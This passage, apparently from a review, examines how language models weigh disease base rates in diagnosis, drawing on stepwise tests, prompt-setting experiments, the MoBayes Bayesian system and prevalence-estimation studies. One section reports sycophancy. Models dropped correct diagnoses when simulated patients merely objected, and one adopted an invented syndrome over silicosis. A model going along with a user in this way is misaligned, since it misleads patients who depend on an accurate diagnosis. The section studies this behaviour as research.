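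"Rare" also has a different definition in each set. Wu and colleagues used the catalog of the US National Organization for Rare Disorders for the teaching cases and the official Chinese directory for the hospital cases, so the same disease could count as rare in one set and common in the other. The Chinese directory may also cover less rare diseases, since the test set named after the Chinese list had the smallest share of ultra-rare diseases in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. It is therefore unsafe to compare the size of the gap across the two sets, though the comparison within each set is still valid under its own definition.

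The most serious limitation is that the routine set has only 31 rare cases. If a model scored 3 instead of 0 on one of them, its average for rare diseases would rise by almost 0.1. Three such changes would erase Gemini's history-only deficit of 0.24, and a single failure would erase o3's lead of 0.03. We estimate a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction for 31 similar cases, based on the published margin for o3 on all 360 routine histories. All the history-only gaps that Wu and colleagues report for routine cases are smaller than that. The agreement of seven models is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they all diagnosed the same 31 patients.

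The teaching results are firmer because they rest on 164 rare cases and 196 common ones. By a similar estimate, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 0.2, so o3's lead of 0.23 is only slightly larger than what could easily occur by chance. RadM-Bench is good evidence that results from teaching cases may not apply to hospital patients, but weak evidence that models are biased against rare diseases in hospitals.

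### A common and a rare disease, one step at a time

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, compared one common disease with one rare disease and gave the models information in stages. They used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that affects about 380 million people worldwide. Another 28 patients had relapsing polychondritis (RP), a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage in several parts of the body. Four Chinese models first read the patient's history and gave three ranked diagnoses. They then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 28:

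| Model | COPD, first answer from history | COPD, final answer | RP, first answer from history | RP, first three answers from history | RP, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

With so little evidence, the low scores on RP after the history alone may partly reflect sound judgment. DeepSeek listed RP in only 12 cases after reading the history, but diagnosed it correctly in 20 after seeing the test results. In at least eight cases, then, the test results led it to a disease it had not listed before. The same happened with Doubao in at least ten cases. These two models had the necessary knowledge and were not firmly anchored to their first hypotheses.

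Kimi and Leftdoctor still missed RP in 21 and 20 cases after seeing the test results. To find out why models went wrong, two researchers read the reasoning behind all 55 incorrect final diagnoses of RP. They identified 61 errors, as some diagnoses had more than one:

| Type of error in RP cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Ignored evidence against another disease, such as a negative test | 21 |
| Overlooked a specific sign of the disease | 14 |
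| Noticed a sign but attributed it to the wrong cause | 9 |
| Noticed signs of a rare disease but preferred a common one | 9 |
| Failed to connect signs from different organs | 8 |

Preferring a common disease despite noticing signs of a rare one comes closest to over-weighting, and it accounts for only 15% of the errors Wang and colleagues examined. Kimi and Leftdoctor made four such errors each, Doubao made one and DeepSeek made none. The count could be too low, because a model with a very low prior for RP might never mention the signs that point to it, and the researchers would then record the error as an overlooked sign. It could also be too high, because the signs a model noticed may have been too weak to outweigh the disease's low base rate. Even so, their study provides one of the few direct counts of this error.

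RP is harder to diagnose than COPD for reasons besides its rarity. COPD mainly affects the lungs and has clear diagnostic criteria, while diagnosing RP requires combining signs from several organs. With only one rare disease and one common one, the study can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity.

When a model has to ask for information, its accuracy can also depend on how early it focuses on particular diseases. In one version of their system, Sanghvi and colleagues told the model to ask questions that would distinguish between its leading candidates. Accuracy varied by 18.1% depending on whether the model began this at the second or the tenth turn of the conversation. They chose the later start, warning that focusing too early on weak hypotheses can cause anchoring.

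### A failure rate above 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) also gave models information in steps. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models had to name the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis and less than 40% on the final diagnosis.

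These rates depend on very strict scoring. In the original exercises, the reader selects all the correct options from a list. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched their answers to the options. A model passed a question only if its answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. A differential diagnosis therefore failed if it omitted one of five correct diseases, or if it included all five but added one of the incorrect options.

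Part of the gap between the two stages could come from the scoring if the differential questions had more options to judge than the final-diagnosis ones. For example, a hypothetical model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get every option right on 61% of three-option questions but only 20% of ten-option questions. Its failure rates would be 39% and 80%, even though it is equally good at judging each option.

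The same models averaged between 81% and 90% on the study's measure of overall accuracy, which suggests that this measure gave credit for partly correct answers. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, says that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That figure and a failure rate of up to 40% cannot both come from the same kind of scoring.

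Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on single answers. They may be right, but the failure rate alone can't show this, because a list can fail by being too long as well as too short. They also turned off optional reasoning settings that might have helped the models. They report failure rates by stage of diagnosis and by patients' age and sex, but not by how rare the disease was, so the rates don't show whether the missing diagnoses were rare.

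### Why a long list may be sound

Models can also list many more diagnoses than a patient's record contains. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. The model is given what doctors had recorded by admission and lists the likely diagnoses. The emergency records contain about 1.4 diagnoses per visit, but GPT-5.5 listed an average of 3.43 and Claude Opus 4.8 listed 5.78. An experienced clinician given the same information for 1,000 of the visits also listed more than the records contain, with an average of 2.58.

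The hospital record is a poor standard for judging how long a list of diagnoses should be. It contains only the diagnoses the hospital billed for, so it omits diseases that a doctor rightly considered and then ruled out. The clinician in the experiment also couldn't examine the patients, and an examination might have ruled out some possibilities. Even if Claude had included every recorded diagnosis, only about a quarter of its list could have matched the record.

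The benefit of a longer list is clearest for dangerous conditions. Li and colleagues looked separately at six that need urgent treatment: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and gastrointestinal bleeding. The clinician named 78% of the recorded cases and Claude named 85%. However, 44% of the clinician's warnings matched a recorded diagnosis, compared with only about a quarter of Claude's. In 200 randomly chosen visits, Claude gave 46 warnings of these conditions, while the records contained 14 diagnoses of them.

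Some of those extra warnings may have been appropriate when Claude gave them, since the right threshold for a warning depends on how harmful it would be to miss the disease, as in the earlier example of the fault that corrupts customers' data. But every warning can lead to tests and delays, and the clinician found nearly as many of the conditions with far fewer false alarms. These comparisons are approximate because Li and colleagues scored the clinician and two of the models on different samples from those used for the other models.

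Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the recorded diagnoses. It listed only about 1.2 diagnoses per visit and agreed with the records better than any other model. Yet it named only 54% of cases of the six dangerous conditions, although 78% of its warnings matched the record. They explain that training on recorded diagnoses rewards a model for leaving out anything that doctors have not yet confirmed. They suggest giving models credit for marking a disease as suspected, so that a model could raise a possibility without presenting it as the diagnosis.

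## Experiments that change the prior and keep the case the same

Some experiments come closer to testing for over-weighting because they give a model the same patient more than once and change only the information about which diseases are likely. Language models do move toward rare diseases when the context makes them more probable, so they are not simply stuck on common ones. However, they also change their diagnoses for reasons that have little to do with probability, and nobody has yet shown that the changes are the right size.

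### The same radiology cases in three settings

Fukushima and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of their 322 quiz cases three times, asking for three diagnoses each time. In the first prompt, they asked the model to answer as a physician and gave no setting. In the second, they told it, correctly, that these were quiz cases for radiologists, where rare diseases, newly described diseases and unusual forms of common diseases come up more often than typical cases. In the third, they told it, falsely, that it was a primary care physician seeing a patient at the clinic.

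| Setting in the prompt | Main diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 (57.8%) | 209 (64.9%) |
| Radiology quiz | 194 (60.2%) | 226 (70.2%) |
| Primary care | 170 (52.8%) | 193 (59.9%) |

Both changes in the last column are statistically significant, though only modestly (p = 0.029 for the quiz setting and 0.027 for primary care). In the quiz setting, the right disease came first in only eight more cases, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

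The changes go in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. The drop in the made-up primary care setting is a sensible response rather than a reasoning error, because common diseases are more likely in a clinic.

In the actinomycosis case described earlier, the model listed pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis (an inflammation of the bowel) and colorectal cancer when it was given no setting and when it was given the primary care setting. In the quiz setting, actinomycosis replaced pelvic inflammatory disease at the top of the list, and the other two diagnoses stayed.

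The first software example used a likelihood ratio of 20 and prior odds of 1 to 99. With those numbers, actinomycosis would have a probability of 17% in a clinic. In a quiz that is equally likely to feature actinomycosis or ordinary pelvic inflammatory disease, the same findings would give actinomycosis a probability of 95%. With these invented figures, the model should give different first answers in the two settings.

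A new prior doesn't explain the whole list, however. The model had ranked pelvic inflammatory disease above diverticulitis, and both are common, so a quiz should make both less likely by a similar amount. Pelvic inflammatory disease should then have come second, behind actinomycosis, but it disappeared from the list. Perhaps the model treated actinomycosis as a more specific name for the same pelvic infection. If so, the quiz prompt may have worked partly by encouraging a more precise answer.

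In another case, the model ranked SAPHO syndrome, a rare disorder of the bones, joints and skin, third when given no setting and first in the quiz setting, but left it out in the primary care setting. In a case of glomus tumor of the breast, a rare growth, the quiz setting instead moved the correct diagnosis from first to second.

The study's biggest gap is its lack of ordinary cases of common diseases as controls. Because the quiz favors unusual diagnoses, a model that names rare diseases more readily can gain many correct answers and lose few. In a clinic, the same tendency could cause many false alarms. Suppose the quiz prompt led the model to wrongly name a rare disease in 5% of ordinary cases. Among 1,000 patients, 10 of them with a rare disease, it would cause about 50 false alarms and could catch at most 10 rare cases. The true rate could be far lower or higher than 5%, and only a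 test that includes ordinary patients can measure it.

The study also can't give a value for *a*, the weight on the prior, because the prompts described the settings in words, without frequencies. Fukushima and colleagues used a single model and ran each prompt once. They suggested repeating the test with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models.

Their result matters for other rare-disease scores because DeepRare's test was not the only one to tell the model that the disease was rare. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* tells the model it is a specialist in rare diseases and asks which rare disease is most likely. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* describes each patient as having an undiagnosed rare disease. Neither test shows whether a model would suspect a rare disease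 without being told to look for one.

### Changing the country or the family history

A patient's country can legitimately affect a diagnosis, because many diseases are more common in some places than in others. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, tested whether two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, use this information sensibly. They took patient data from a community study of chronic kidney disease in Bangladesh and gave the models nine facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes and blood in the urine. They then changed only the country in the prompt, to each of 25 others.

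Munira and Kabir kept 65 patients with kidney disease for the experiment. Qwen3 correctly diagnosed all 65 when the country was given as Bangladesh, but as few as 50 when it was given as another country. Mistral's answers changed less. The models' answers differed even between countries with similar rates of kidney disease, so the shifts look more like reactions to a country's name than the use of a base rate.

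The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the researchers had kept only people whom both models diagnosed correctly under the original prompt. Among the 65 with kidney disease, the number of positive diagnoses could only stay the same or fall, so some of the drop may come from unstable borderline answers. But nearly all of the 91 people without the disease kept their correct diagnosis, so the instability mostly led to missed disease rather than false alarms. Chronic kidney disease is common, so the experiment tests how models use context and provides little evidence about rarity.

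Family history is a stronger clue. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) took a case of myasthenia gravis, an uncommon disease that causes muscle weakness, and removed the patient's family history of it. Two models then favored the diagnosis by a much smaller margin, and one of them changed its first answer. Some change is justified, because a disease in the family can raise a patient's risk. But the family history also named the disease in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the added risk.

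Even irrelevant details can change a diagnosis. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), adding such details changed Gemini's answer in 4 of 10 cases and ChatGPT's in 3 of 10. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason for caution about all these experiments, because a model may change its answer when the context changes without having revised a probability.

### A separate program for the probabilities

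In a language model the prior is hidden, so researchers can only nudge it through the prompt. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, put it in a table that anyone can edit. Their system, MoBayes, interviews a patient. A language model handles the conversation, and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule to a table that lists how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs with it. The interview works as follows:

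1. The program gives every disease in the table its prior probability.
2. The language model translates the patient's opening complaint into findings from a fixed list, and the program updates the probabilities.
3. The program chooses the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, and the language model puts the question into plain words.
4. The language model classifies the patient's reply, and the program updates the probabilities again.
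5. After at least 12 questions, the program names the leading disease as soon as its probability passes a threshold. If no disease passes before the questions run out, it gives no diagnosis.

The language model never sees the probabilities, so its own beliefs about which diseases are common can't directly affect the result.

Patients often hedge, and the program discounts evidence when they do. The language model attaches a confidence label to each reply, which the program converts to a weight *c* between 0.05 and 1:

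effective likelihood = *c* × likelihood + (1 − *c*)

Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with disease A and 4% of those with disease B. A clear "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of A. "I think so" has a weight of 0.5, so the effective likelihoods are 0.90 and 0.52, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. When the diagnosis of a rare disease depends on one telling symptom, a patient's uncertainty about that symptom can easily remove most of the evidence for the disease.

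The program chooses questions by their expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. If A and B start out equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty, and asking about this symptom removes half of it on average. If A has a prior of only 1%, there is much less uncertainty to remove, and the same question removes just 0.03 bits on average. The program will then tend to ask about something else. A low prior therefore counts against a rare disease both when the program calculates its probability and when it chooses which evidence to collect.

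For its main tests, MoBayes used a table of 49 diseases and 314 findings, with frequencies from about a million artificial patient records in the DDXPlus dataset. The program adds one to every count (Laplace smoothing) so that no single finding can rule out a disease.

It also treats findings as independent once the disease is known, but real symptoms often are not. Fever and chills, for example, usually occur together, so counting them as separate evidence exaggerates the likelihood ratio. When the findings point to a rare disease, this has the same effect on the ranking as giving the prior too little weight.

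### GPT-5.4 against its own estimates

A system that uses a million records has an advantage over a language model without access to them. To remove this advantage, Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 estimate how often each finding occurs in 18 diseases and put the estimates in a table. They also generated the test patients from GPT-5.4's estimates. GPT-5.4 then interviewed these patients on its own, while MoBayes interviewed them using the table and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, to handle the language. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1.

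Both kinds of doctor could decline to give a diagnosis, so the score combines two quantities. One is *A*, the accuracy on cases where the doctor committed to a diagnosis, and the other is *C*, the share of cases where it committed. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*AC* / (*A* + *C*)

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is low, so a doctor that is always right but commits in only 20% of cases scores 33. A doctor that always commits scores 75 with an accuracy of 60% and 95 with an accuracy of 90%, so the score is not the percentage of correct diagnoses.

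| Doctor | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95 | 75 |
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4's table | 83 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 88 | 79 |
| MoBayes with Gemini's table | 69 | 82 |

Kesmen and colleagues infer that GPT-5.4 has the knowledge to diagnose the rare diseases but can't use it consistently in conversation. The result is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause, since GPT-5.4 itself produced the table. But across all the patients MoBayes scored 83 and GPT-5.4 scored 84, because MoBayes lost about as much on common diseases as it gained on rare ones.

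GPT-5.4's lower score on rare diseases may also reflect good judgment. The researchers generated 30 patients for each disease and chose 50 of them for the test, including at least one with each disease. Rare diseases therefore came up more often than they would in a hospital, just as rare faults do in an even mix of software faults. A doctor using accurate real-world base rates would do well on the common diseases and worse on the rare ones, as GPT-5.4 did.

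Two details of the test favor MoBayes. The researchers generated each patient's findings independently of one another, as the program assumes, but findings in real patients are not independent. They also chose the program's threshold for committing to a diagnosis using the same patients on which they reported its scores, while GPT-5.4 had to decide for itself when to commit.

The main test, with 50 DDXPlus patients, gives a different picture of GPT-5.4. Kesmen and colleagues sorted the 49 diseases by how common they are and divided them into three groups. These are the shares of patients for whom the first diagnosis was right:

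| Diseases | Patients | GPT-5.4 alone | MoBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 most common | 20 | 55% | 90% |
| 17 in the middle | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| 16 rarest | 13 | 54% | 69% |

The language model alone was only one percentage point less accurate on the rarest diseases (7 of 13 patients) than on the most common ones (11 of 20), although Kesmen and colleagues write that it "degrades sharply on rare diseases" and blame the frequency of diseases in its training text. Its combined score fell from 67 to 61, but the score for MoBayes fell further, from 95 to 83. MoBayes was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the rare diseases, but its accuracy depended more on how common the disease was.

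GPT-5.4's prompt may have affected its answers too. It gave the model the role of an emergency physician and included the advice to "consider common and serious diagnoses", so even a clear drop on rare diseases could have come partly from the prompt.

### Replacing the prior with a flat one

MoBayes keeps its prior in a table, so Kesmen and colleagues could replace it and run the same 50 patients again. The original prior came from the DDXPlus records, in which the most common disease is about 200 times as frequent as the rarest. The replacement was a uniform prior, which gave each of the 49 diseases a probability of about 2%.

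| Diseases | Patients | Correct with the original prior | Correct with the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Medium | 17 | 13 (76%) | 11 (65%) |
| Rare | 13 | 8 (62%) | 10 (77%) |
| All | 50 | 35 (70%) | 35 (70%) |

Bayes' rule predicts this trade-off. Raising the prior of rare diseases makes the program better at finding them but also makes it misdiagnose more of the other patients. In this test, the gain and the loss were two patients each.

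The uniform prior's apparent benefit could be noise, since two patients are too few to support a firm conclusion and MoBayes varied by more than that between runs. Kesmen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% in this experiment, 76% in another and 78% in their main comparison, all with GPT-5.4-nano, the original prior and the same 50 patients. On common diseases alone, accuracy was 70% here and 90% in the main comparison, a difference of four patients.

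The mix of test patients also favors the uniform prior. The 16 rarest diseases account for 26% of these patients, which is close to the 33% an even mix would give and probably far above their share in the original records. If 70% of patients in practice had a common disease, 25% a medium one and 5% a rare one, the accuracies in the table imply that diagnoses would be correct for 71% of patients with the original prior and 69% with the uniform prior.

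Kesmen and colleagues explain that replacing the uneven prior changed little because the program asks at least 12 questions, which usually provide enough evidence to outweigh the prior. Twelve answers can cancel a 200-fold difference in priors if they favor the rare disease by an average ratio of 1.56 each. The prior matters more when evidence is scarce, as in a short hospital history.

The prior influences which questions the program asks, so the comparison doesn't hold the evidence constant. The program may have found more rare diseases with a uniform prior because it gave them more weight, or because it asked better questions about them. Giving both versions the same complete list of findings would separate the two effects.

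Another option is to use a more accurate prior, such as the frequency of each disease among people of the patient's age group and sex. With this prior, the program diagnosed 37 of the 50 patients correctly, two more than with either of the other priors. That difference could also be due to chance, but in principle a prior that fits the patient can improve diagnosis without favoring rare diseases in general.

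Many of MoBayes's mistakes came from errors in the evidence, which a better prior would not remove. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses from versions of the system with six different language models. In 41 of them, the program had recorded more than two symptoms that the patient did not have, which either the simulated patient or the language model had introduced.

Asking a language model to reason with Bayes' rule is not a dependable way to correct its use of priors. Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano diagnose 100 DDXPlus patients, asking it to state probabilities and update them after each answer. It got 60% right, compared with 52% when they asked only for step-by-step reasoning and 82% when the same model worked inside MoBayes. On another 100 cases, based on medical exam questions, asking for Bayesian reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 63%.

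Unlike a language model alone, MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its table. Every other disease has a prior of zero, so the best MoBayes can do for a patient with an unlisted disease is decline to answer.

### A patient who insists on a rare disease

Patients also supply context, and some are convinced they have a rare disease. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested how nine models respond to such patients. They rewrote 1,391 cases from medical exams and published reports in the first person and asked each model for five ranked diagnoses. A simulated patient then replied three times, insisting on a particular diagnosis without adding any symptoms or test results.

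In one version, the patient claims to have a rare disease, describes months of research and complains that doctors only ever offer the most common diagnosis. The researchers compared this patient with two others who named no disease at all. The figures are averages over the nine models:

| What the patient did | Model changed its leading diagnosis | Model adopted the patient's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
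| Asked practical questions | about 16% | does not apply |
| Expressed doubt but named no disease | 65.0% | does not apply |
| Insisted on a supposedly rare disease | 85.7% | 43.0% |

The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the supposedly rare disease in 9.3% of conversations and Llama-3.1-8B in 71.1%. Patients who used other arguments, such as citing another AI system, persuaded the models less often, with averages between 12.6% and 21.9%.

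Some shift toward rare diseases could be justified in real life. If several doctors have failed to help a patient, the obvious explanations are less likely than they were at the first visit. But this makes rare diseases in general more likely, and gives little support to the particular one the patient has in mind. A patient's conviction is also usually weak evidence. If people with a disease were ten times as likely to insist they had it as people without it, a prior of 0.1% would rise to only about 1%.

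Most of the shifts are even harder to defend given the diagnoses that the patients proposed. None of the diagnoses behind the 43.0% figure was correct. Some were plausible alternatives, some were unrelated diseases and some were invented. The patient's story also supplied the label "rare", even though the proposed disease could be common. Base rates cannot justify diagnosing an invented disease, yet Gemma-3-27B adopted one in 50.0% of conversations across all the arguing patients. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

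In one of these conversations, a 60-year-old man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years described a year of breathlessness and a chest X-ray typical of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. Gemma-3-27B correctly ranked silicosis first. The patient, who in this case feared the diagnosis and wanted a milder one, asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", a name the researchers had made up. Gemma ranked the made-up syndrome first after one message and gave it the highest possible confidence by the next.

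Many of these models gave up a well-supported diagnosis as soon as someone objected, often when the person only expressed doubt, so they were not holding on to common diagnoses too firmly. Even Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations in which the patient expressed doubt and named no alternative. This is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user, and it can push a diagnosis toward a rare disease or away from one. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found a related weakness in six models, which became much less accurate when simulated patients showed cognitive biases. An ordinary conversation changed their accuracy by at most six percentage points, so the drop came mainly from the patients' biases.

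Most models responded to the merits of the patient's suggestion to some degree. Eight of the nine adopted a correct suggestion more often than any wrong one. The difference was very small for some, and Gemma-3-27B adopted the correct diagnosis only 1.4 points more often than a plausible wrong one. Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' optional reasoning modes, so these figures don't show whether a model that reasons at length would weigh a patient's claim more carefully.

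## Models' estimates of how common a cause is

Unlike MoBayes, a language model working alone has no table of priors, and its estimates of how common a disease or fault is come mostly from its training text. Researchers have found that these estimates are often poor, but the errors are not consistently biased toward common causes. When models estimate the probability of one particular disease, they tend to put it too high.

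### How predicting text produces a prior

In its main training, a language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose "pneumonia" follows a certain kind of sentence 30% of the time. If we count only whether the next word is "pneumonia", a model that gives it a probability of 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 at 50% and 0.76 at 10%. The average penalty is lowest when the probability matches how often the word follows such sentences, so training pushes the model toward the frequencies in its text.

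These frequencies can affect answers even when they should make no difference. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so the coded message fully determines the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

GPT-4 seems to over-weight the prior, which should not matter here because the evidence is decisive. But it may have made mistakes when shifting the letters, and a reader who can make out only some of the letters is right to prefer a sentence that makes sense. The experiment is good evidence that text frequency influences answers, but weaker evidence that it influences them too much. It also tested improbable sentences rather than rare causes.

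### Frequency in text and frequency in the world

People don't write about diseases in proportion to how many patients have them. Suppose a common disease affects 1 person in 100 and produces one article for every 10,000 patients, while a rare disease affects 1 in 100,000 and produces one article for every 10 patients. In a population of 10 million, each disease would have ten articles, although the common one would have 1,000 times as many patients. A model that learned how common diseases are from these articles would treat the two as equally likely and diagnose the rare one far too often. It would diagnose a rare disease too seldom if nobody had written about it.

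Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, examined how diseases are linked to demographic groups in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and how those links influence models' outputs. They found discrepancies between these results and the actual rates of each disease in different groups in the United States. *Cross-Care* concerns who gets a disease, but a diagnostician also needs to know which of two diseases is more common. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), which made a similar comparison using GPT-4's outputs, notes that developers rarely disclose their training data. This makes it hard to trace a model's estimates to their source.

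Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found that models handle clinical jargon better when it appears more often in training text, but that jargon common in hospital notes is often rare in that text. A model may therefore misread a finding that doctors write down every day, which would weaken the evidence for a disease regardless of how common the model estimates the disease to be.

### Asking models for population rates

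Asking a model directly is the simplest way to learn its estimates of how common things are. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) wrote 169 sets of questions based on ten large sources of US data, including health surveys that cover diabetes, asthma and blood pressure. The questions are about rates in particular groups, such as the chance that a 45-year-old non-smoking woman of a certain weight has diabetes.

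For yes-or-no questions about several characteristics at once, the score compares the model's error with that of an uninformed answer:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of the uninformed answer)

The uninformed answer is 0%, 50% or 100%, whichever is closest to the true rate. If the true rate is 12%, the uninformed answer is 0%, which is off by 12 points. A model that answers 9% is off by 3 points, a quarter of that error, and scores 75. A model that answers 24% or more is off by at least 12 points and scores 0.

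The best open-weight models averaged 41 out of 100 on questions about one characteristic and 33 on questions about several. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models on a selection of the harder questions, but giving everyone the national average would have scored 46 on that selection. Plečko and colleagues conclude that all the models would score close to zero if this were the baseline. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 tasks without web access, and searching the web didn't improve its score on any of them.

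The test's answer format makes it unsuitable for rare conditions. The lowest answers a model can choose are "0%" and "0%–5%", and the scoring treats the second as 2.5%. If a condition affects 1% of every group, "0%" is off by 1 percentage point and "0%–5%" by 1.5, so even a model that has learned the exact rate scores zero. The low scores are therefore better evidence about common conditions than about rare ones.

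The scores also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked whether a person of a certain kind had a condition, and took the probability the model gave to the answer "yes" as the rate, the best scores fell to 22 and 17. So a model's stated estimate can be better than the one implied by the probability it gives to an answer.

### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

Doctors need the probability that a particular patient has a disease rather than its rate in a population. The pre-test probability is this chance given everything known before a test, including symptoms. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five short cases from an earlier survey of 553 clinicians, running each 100 times. The table shows the median estimates before a test and after a positive result, alongside ranges based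 on scientific studies.

| Case | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after positive test | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia, before test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischemia, after positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
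| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after positive test | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Hypothetical disease, after positive test | 2% | 2% | 95% |

Before testing, the clinicians' median estimate of the probability of disease was too high in all four medical cases, and GPT-4's was too high in three. Both therefore tended to suspect uncommon diseases too readily. These overestimates are wrong priors rather than neglected ones, although people often call them base-rate neglect. We can use the figures to distinguish the two errors.

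In the pneumonia case, the reference ranges imply that a positive test has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, while GPT-4's own medians imply about 7.4. With the correct ratio, GPT-4's starting estimate of 72% would have risen to 87% instead of 95%, so its prior was wrong and it also overestimated the strength of the test. In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's starting estimate was several times too high, but it gave the test too little weight. These errors partly canceled, and its final estimate of 8% was within the reference range.

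Cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, gives the clearest sign of neglect of the prior. GPT-4's estimate before the test, 3%, was good. The reference ranges suggest a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 3, so the estimate after a positive test should have stayed low, but GPT-4 gave 69%. Ignoring the prior and using a ratio of 2 to 3 would give 67% to 75%. GPT-4 could also have reached 69% by greatly overestimating the test's reliability, with a ratio of about 72.

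The question in the urinary case described the patient as having a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without an infection. Some clinicians noticed the error, while GPT-4 apparently accepted the label. Its high estimate may therefore reflect how it read the case more than how common it rates such infections.

GPT-4 did best on the hypothetical disease, a formal probability problem, where it gave the correct answer of 2% while the clinicians' median answer was 95%. It could calculate the probability when it was given the numbers, but often went wrong when it had to supply them itself. Rodman and colleagues tested a 2023 model on simple cases, so newer models may do better on both kinds of problem.

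### Next-word probability is not pre-test probability

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether the probabilities a language model gives to words can be used as probabilities of disease. They used the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% had an arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) and 11% had heart failure. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

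The researchers obtained probabilities in two ways. They asked the model whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and compared the probabilities of the two letters. They also asked the model to state a percentage. They scored both methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The average AUROC was 49.9% for the letter probabilities and 50.9% for the stated percentages, so neither method distinguished patients with the disease from those without it.

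The letter probabilities also hardly varied, staying between 32.3% and 33.7%. A model that gives every patient a 33% probability would be off by about 10 points for sepsis, 17 for arrhythmia and 22 for heart failure. The published errors are close to these, at 7 points for sepsis, 18 to 21 for arrhythmia and 21 to 25 for heart failure. The estimates were less accurate for less common diseases because they barely changed with how common the disease was.

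When the models gave percentages for heart failure, the errors were even larger, at 59 points for Mistral and 77 for Llama. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so Llama's average error of 77 points means its estimates were far too high, averaging at least 66%. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut Llama's error to 1 point. A real difference in risk between men and women can't explain such a large change, so the original percentages probably did not reflect a stable internal estimate of how common heart failure is.

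The records did contain useful information, since a conventional classifier trained on the same patients did better than both methods, as did one that used the language models' internal activations. Gao and colleagues tested only two models, both now old, but their result is a strong reason not to read a prior directly from word probabilities.

### Poor priors and poor updating

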